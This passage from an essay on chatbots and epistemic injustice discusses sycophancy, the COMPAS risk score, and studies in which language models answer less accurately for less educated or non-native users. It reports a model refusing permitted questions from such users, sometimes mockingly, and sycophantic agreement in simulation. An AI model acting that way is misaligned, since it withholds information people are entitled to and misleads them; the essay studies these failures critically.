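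Sycophancy could even help Claire. If she says she grew up believing in white superiority but now doubts it, an agreeable chatbot will tend to support the doubt. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a truthful sycophant would then show her items favouring the old belief only 16% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. She would probably drop the belief sooner, but the same chatbot would just as readily help someone else abandon a true belief. She would learn more by also asking for the best case on each side, without first saying which she hopes is right.

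## Whether disadvantaged users lose most

Asking a chatbot for the best case on each side, and noticing which is weaker, takes skills that some people have had far more chance to learn than others. Coeckelbergh thinks such inequality is widespread. He believes well-educated people and powerful figures in the technology industry have more epistemic agency because they have more power over their own beliefs and other people's. He asks whether the rest are often "epistemic patients", people whom others know things about but who do little of the knowing themselves.

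Coeckelbergh argues for all this without measuring it, and few others have tried to measure it. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) notes that research on algorithmic fairness mostly compares how often programs make wrong predictions about different groups. It proposes measuring the gap between an ideal state and the actual one. If a witness is right 90% of the time but listeners treat her as right 60% of the time, her credibility deficit is 0.3. So far, the measures have been tried only in a simulation. Measuring epistemic agency this way would also require a figure for how much control people should ideally have over their beliefs, and it's hard to see where that figure would come from. It is easier to find out whether chatbots give some people worse answers than others.

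### Is Claire oppressed?

Claire is an awkward example of disadvantage because she is white in a society where white people hold more power. Her disadvantage lies in what her community taught her and what her feed shows her. Coeckelbergh describes this disadvantage using ideas from three other philosophers.

Kristie Dotson defines *epistemic oppression* as persistent, unwarranted exclusion from using shared resources to produce knowledge. Coeckelbergh extends the definition to consuming knowledge. He says Claire was oppressed because she had too little access to the science on race, had met too few moral and political ideas that oppose racism, and lived in surroundings that discouraged her from changing her mind.

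Miranda Fricker defines *epistemic injustice* as a wrong done to people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads listeners to believe someone less than they should. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, give the example of Flint, Michigan, where officials dismissed residents' complaints about foul tap water that turned out to contain lead. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of their own experience because their society has no concept for it, as when women had no term for sexual harassment. Coeckelbergh applies Fricker's idea to whole kinds of knowledge, and suggests that AI does people an injustice if it systematically crowds out causal or moral knowledge.

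Charles Mills used the term *white ignorance* for the false beliefs about race that white people hold because of racial domination. Seen this way, Claire's mistake isn't just bad luck.

The ideas from Dotson and Fricker don't fit Claire very well, because nobody in the example disbelieves her because of who she is. Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, stress that Fricker meant a kind of discrimination, not an unfair share of goods such as schooling. By that standard, Claire has at most an unfair share of good evidence. Mills's ideas fit her better, but he draws attention to the people she looks down on, who probably suffer more from her ignorance than she does. Coeckelbergh could rightly reply that someone can be badly informed through no fault of her own and also harm others as a result, but that doesn't make Claire evidence that the less powerful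 lose most.

Better evidence would come from people who are worse off than Claire. A chatbot might give them worse answers, they might have fewer means of checking the answers they get, or an institution might judge them with a program they never use themselves.

### A prisoner and his risk score

Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York State, had a model record of rehabilitation. The parole board still turned him down, citing his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. The score depends partly on a survey, and the company that makes COMPAS treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret.

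Rodriguez compared his survey and score with those of other inmates and worked out that one question had probably pushed his score up. His supervisor, who was responsible for giving reasons for or against his parole, agreed and wrote to ask for a new assessment, but the letter had no effect. As Symons and Alvarado admit, nobody without access to the program can tell whether Rodriguez found the right question.

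They think the secrecy was a hermeneutical injustice to Rodriguez because it kept him from understanding what the system had done to him. They also think it harmed the supervisor's standing as a witness, because officials believed the program over a supervisor who knew Rodriguez. The board members couldn't inspect the program either, but they had chosen to work with it and their freedom didn't depend on it.

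Rodriguez gathered evidence, compared cases and reached a reasonable conclusion, all from prison, so he was hardly a passive "epistemic patient". His beliefs were probably better justified than the board's, but he had no power over what the board believed. The case supports Coeckelbergh's claim about power over other people's beliefs, but offers little evidence on whether algorithms reduce people's control over their own.

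Whether COMPAS is racially biased is a separate dispute. Journalists found that its errors differed between Black and white defendants. Symons and Alvarado say the method behind this finding was faulty, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the question may be more complicated.

A risk score can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose a program labels 500 of the 1,000 people in one group high-risk, and 200 of the 1,000 in another. In both groups, 60% of those labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low-risk. In the first group, 600 people never reoffend, and 200 of them (33%) are labelled high-risk. In the second, 720 never reoffend, and 80 of them (11%) are labelled high-risk. The label indicates the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but people who never reoffend are three times as likely to receive it in the first. A prisoner who wanted to challenge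 his score on these grounds would need data on thousands of other people and some training in statistics.

### Telling a chatbot who is asking

The best-known test of unequal answers is by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They gave three language models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the supposed user. One set had 1,000 school science questions, and another had 817 questions about common misconceptions. In one experiment the biographies were nearly identical apart from education and country. The table gives the percentage of science questions that each model answered correctly:

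| Supposed user | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| Highly educated American | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Highly educated Iranian | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Less educated American | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Less educated Iranian | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by about 4 points for the less educated American and by 26 for the less educated Iranian, so the two disadvantages together lowered accuracy far more than either did alone. GPT-4's accuracy was about the same for everyone here, though it fell by 2 to 3 points for a different set of less educated users. Llama 3 was less accurate with any biography, and less accurate for the educated American than for the less educated one. It was a much smaller model, and the extra text alone may have lowered its accuracy.

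All three models also answered the questions about misconceptions significantly less accurately for users whose biographies were in non-native English, such as Alexei, a fisherman from a Russian village.

Claude refused to answer 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone. About 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. When a user with no biography asked which bombs release a much larger share of their energy as heat than conventional bombs do, Claude answered "nuclear". It told a less educated Russian who asked the same question that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives, and suggested fishing or folk music instead.

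Refusals counted against accuracy, so part of the drop in Claude's accuracy came from questions it declined to answer. When someone trying to revise a belief gets a refusal, her beliefs stay the same and she knows to look elsewhere, whereas a confident wrong answer may give her a new false belief.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from people's ratings, since raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already think. Training meant to stop models from misinforming people might also make them withhold information from users who seem unlikely to understand. The biographies were mostly crude stereotypes written by a language model, and few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. But a chatbot with access to earlier conversations may already have a good deal of information about its user.

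### Newer models

These models are now more than two years old, and later tests mostly find smaller differences. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 with 18 identities, such as "unemployed" and "senior citizen". The model's accuracy on questions about misconceptions varied by up to 3.8%. Signals inside the model distinguished true answers from false ones about equally well for every identity, so the model apparently had the same information available each time but used it differently.

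Across the three models tested, factual accuracy varied most with the user's education. Telling the models to ignore identity did not work reliably. Rewriting each question to remove irrelevant personal details worked much better, reducing the variation by 77% on average.

Memory may matter less than Poole-Dayan and colleagues feared. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that models' accuracy on philosophy questions fell by an average of 14 points when users stated an opinion, and by 15 when the models were also given personal information about the user. This suggests that users' stated opinions can affect a chatbot's accuracy more than personal information about them, although the test wasn't designed to compare educated users with less educated ones.

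Models may also adjust how they explain things. In *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), four models gave more complex explanations to students with high-income profiles than to students with low-income ones. On one set of Indian exam questions, GPT-4o-mini's explanations were 0.43 school grades harder for richer students. The difference is small, and a simpler explanation may be better, but income is a poor guide to what a student can follow. Symons and Alvarado argue that people can be wronged in this way even when they benefit. Their example is a television comedy in which a teacher gives a Black pupil extra help because she wrongly assumes he is less capable than his classmates.

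Users can also get worse answers because of how they write, even if they reveal nothing else about themselves. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a language model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 models. The requests were for help with writing tasks, such as drafting a message or a summary. Another model rated the responses from 1 to 5.

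Each aspect of a request's fluency was rated on a four-point scale, and each extra point was associated with a response 0.04 to 0.14 points better. At 0.14 points, a request rated at the top of the scale would get a response 0.42 points better than one rated at the bottom, about twice the gain from a model ten times as large. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but when a request had few ideas or poor organisation, the response did too.

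Some of this may be unavoidable, because a request with less developed ideas gives a model less to work with. For the same reason, the problem isn't limited to foreigners, since a native speaker who left school early may find it just as hard to set out what she wants. Still, all the models in this test had freely available weights, and none of these newer studies tries Poole-Dayan and colleagues' biographies on the strongest chatbots of 2026. The gap for less educated users has probably shrunk, but these results don't show that it has closed.

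The gap in a model's performance between languages depends heavily on the languages and the subject. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.2 points higher in Persian, and Grok 4 scored 2.5 points higher in English, the largest gap of the four. GPT-5 beat Claude by 8.7 points overall, so switching from Claude to GPT-5 would help an Iranian student more than switching languages.

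Engineering is much the same everywhere, though, and Persian has far more text online than many languages. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found more errors in Swahili and Burmese. It also describes a test in which models did well on everyday American culture but much worse on Ethiopian culture when the questions were in Amharic.

### Injustice to users and to the people described

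Kay and colleagues treat unequal answers as one of four kinds of epistemic injustice that generative AI can cause:

| Kind | What happens | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats claims from its training data that discredit people | ChatGPT repeated the claim that victims of the Parkland school shooting were hired actors |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use a model to discredit others on purpose | Users of the forum 4chan shared instructions for making white supremacist images with Microsoft's image generator |
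| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model misrepresents experiences because it lacks cultural context | Midjourney drew Native Americans and feudal Japanese warriors with broad American smiles |
| Hermeneutical access injustice | People get worse information because of who they are | GPT-3.5 gave lower death tolls for Israeli airstrikes in Hebrew than in Arabic |

Only access injustice concerns the quality of the answers users get. The other three mainly harm the people the output describes, including people who have never used a chatbot. A bereaved parent from Parkland loses credibility if a stranger reads in a chatbot's answer that she is an actress, just as Rodriguez's supervisor lost credibility when a score was trusted instead.

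Some of these examples fit Fricker's idea only loosely. According to Symons and Alvarado, she wanted to keep epistemic injustice separate from deliberate deception, because a liar may know that his victim is reliable. The people making racist propaganda on 4chan may be doing something worse than misjudging others' credibility. The Parkland example comes from an early 2023 test in which researchers asked ChatGPT for false stories, and by 2026 popular chatbots mostly debunked the foreign propaganda that testers gave them.

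The airstrike example is more troubling for belief revision. Someone who asks in Hebrew gets a figure but no indication that asking in Arabic would produce a different one. She could find out by asking in both languages, but that is hard for people who speak only one.

In *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, Miragoli (2024) offers an explanation for gaps like these. He argues that machine learning programs are *epistemically conformist*, meaning that they treat information as relevant because it is common. They find patterns by how often things occur in their data, so they handle common questions well and unusual ones badly. Google, for example, finds plenty about the meaning of "Hey Jude" but much less about a song by the Italian singer Paolo Conte. Because richer white men write a disproportionate share of what is online, the uncommon material is often what minorities need.

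In Miragoli's main example, a girl called Irina has feelings for other girls and searches Google to understand those feelings. She finds mostly heterosexual and sexualised material, and each new search returns more of the same. Miragoli calls this *zetetic injustice*, a wrong done to people as inquirers. He thinks obstructing their inquiry wrongs them even if they would have discovered nothing new.

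Miragoli concedes that conformism can do good as well as harm, because the minority views that a program screens out might belong to climate scientists or to neo-Nazis. Claire might benefit from conformism, because white supremacism is common in her village but not in most writing about genetics. A program that favoured the majority view could show her better evidence than her neighbours would.

Real search engines also don't always favour the majority. Dylann Roof said that his search phrase led him to the white supremacist group that used it as a slogan. A minority can dominate the results for its own vocabulary, which would help Irina if she knew what words to search for. But someone only starting to understand her feelings may not know the words yet. Chatbots could make this easier, since she could describe what she feels in ordinary language. The results for Ethiopian culture suggest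 that this works less well for people whose lives appear less often in the training data.

### Who can catch a wrong answer

Poole-Dayan and colleagues say that the users who get the worst answers are also the least able to notice. This is plausible, but they tested models, not people. A woman whose sister is a doctor can call her to check a chatbot's medical advice, while someone without such a relative may only have another website to check it against.

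It also helps to know that a program is selecting what one sees, since Claire can't discount the filtering otherwise. In the experiment on X, people using the chronological feed were more likely to have been to college. This is an indirect clue to who knows about the filtering, because people who switch feeds presumably know there is an algorithm to switch off. But the difference in education is small, and many people who know about the algorithm may like what it shows them.

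Evidence about persuasion is similarly indirect. In the experiment on AI summaries of health issues, summaries that stressed benefits had the most effect on people who knew little about the issue. This fits Coeckelbergh's view, but highly educated people, such as history professors, may also know little about a health issue. The average effects of persuasive or debunking chatbots don't show whether less educated people respond differently.

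Even if less educated people did change their minds more, that wouldn't necessarily mean they had less control over their beliefs. Suppose accurate corrections move two groups by 15 points each, while false claims move the first group by 5 points and the second by 15. Both groups are equally open to good evidence, but the second is much worse at resisting bad evidence, and an experiment that tested only accurate corrections would miss this difference. Researchers would need to test both kinds of claim on the same groups to find out which has more control over its beliefs.

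### People who had no expert to ask

Chatbots may instead help disadvantaged people most. Wealthier people have always been able to pay a tutor or a lawyer to explain things patiently. Someone who could never afford one can now ask a chatbot for an explanation, say that she didn't understand it, and ask again late at night without embarrassment.

Users who get worse answers from a chatbot can still gain more from it than users who get better ones. Suppose an educated man would get 90% of a set of questions right by asking his friends, and a chatbot raises this to 95%. A woman with fewer contacts would get 50% right, and the chatbot, though it serves her less well, raises this to 80%. She gains six times as much as he does. Whether she loses out depends, as with Claire's feed, on what one compares the technology with. She gains 30 points compared with having no chatbot, but scores 15 points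 lower than she would if the chatbot served her as well as it serves him.

These figures are invented, and direct evidence for the optimistic case is thin. The near-equal exam results in Persian and English show that good technical answers aren't available only to English speakers. *Need or Reputation* (2026) describes simulations in which models decided who should get scarce academic resources, such as paywalled articles. GPT, Gemini and Claude strongly favoured people from low-income countries, while the smaller models Gemma and Llama favoured the Global North. But giving someone an article is different from explaining it well, and neither result shows that poorer or less educated people learn more from chatbots than others do.

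People also have to use a chatbot to benefit from it. *The AI Gap* (2025), a survey that included 6,482 real prompts, found that upper-class people used chatbots more often, and more for technical work such as coding and data analysis. If that pattern holds, the people who could benefit most from chatbots may benefit less in practice.

A user can get more correct answers without gaining more control over what she believes. The woman who goes from 50% to 80% correct answers has many more true beliefs, but if she can't tell which fifth of the answers are wrong, she depends on the chatbot for her true and false beliefs alike. An explanation she can follow and question would help more than a bare answer, so it matters whether models give poorer users simpler explanations or just shorter ones.

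Better explanations would do little for people in Rodriguez's position. A chatbot might have helped him compare the inmates' surveys more quickly, but he already had good evidence, and the officials who could have acted on it ignored it.
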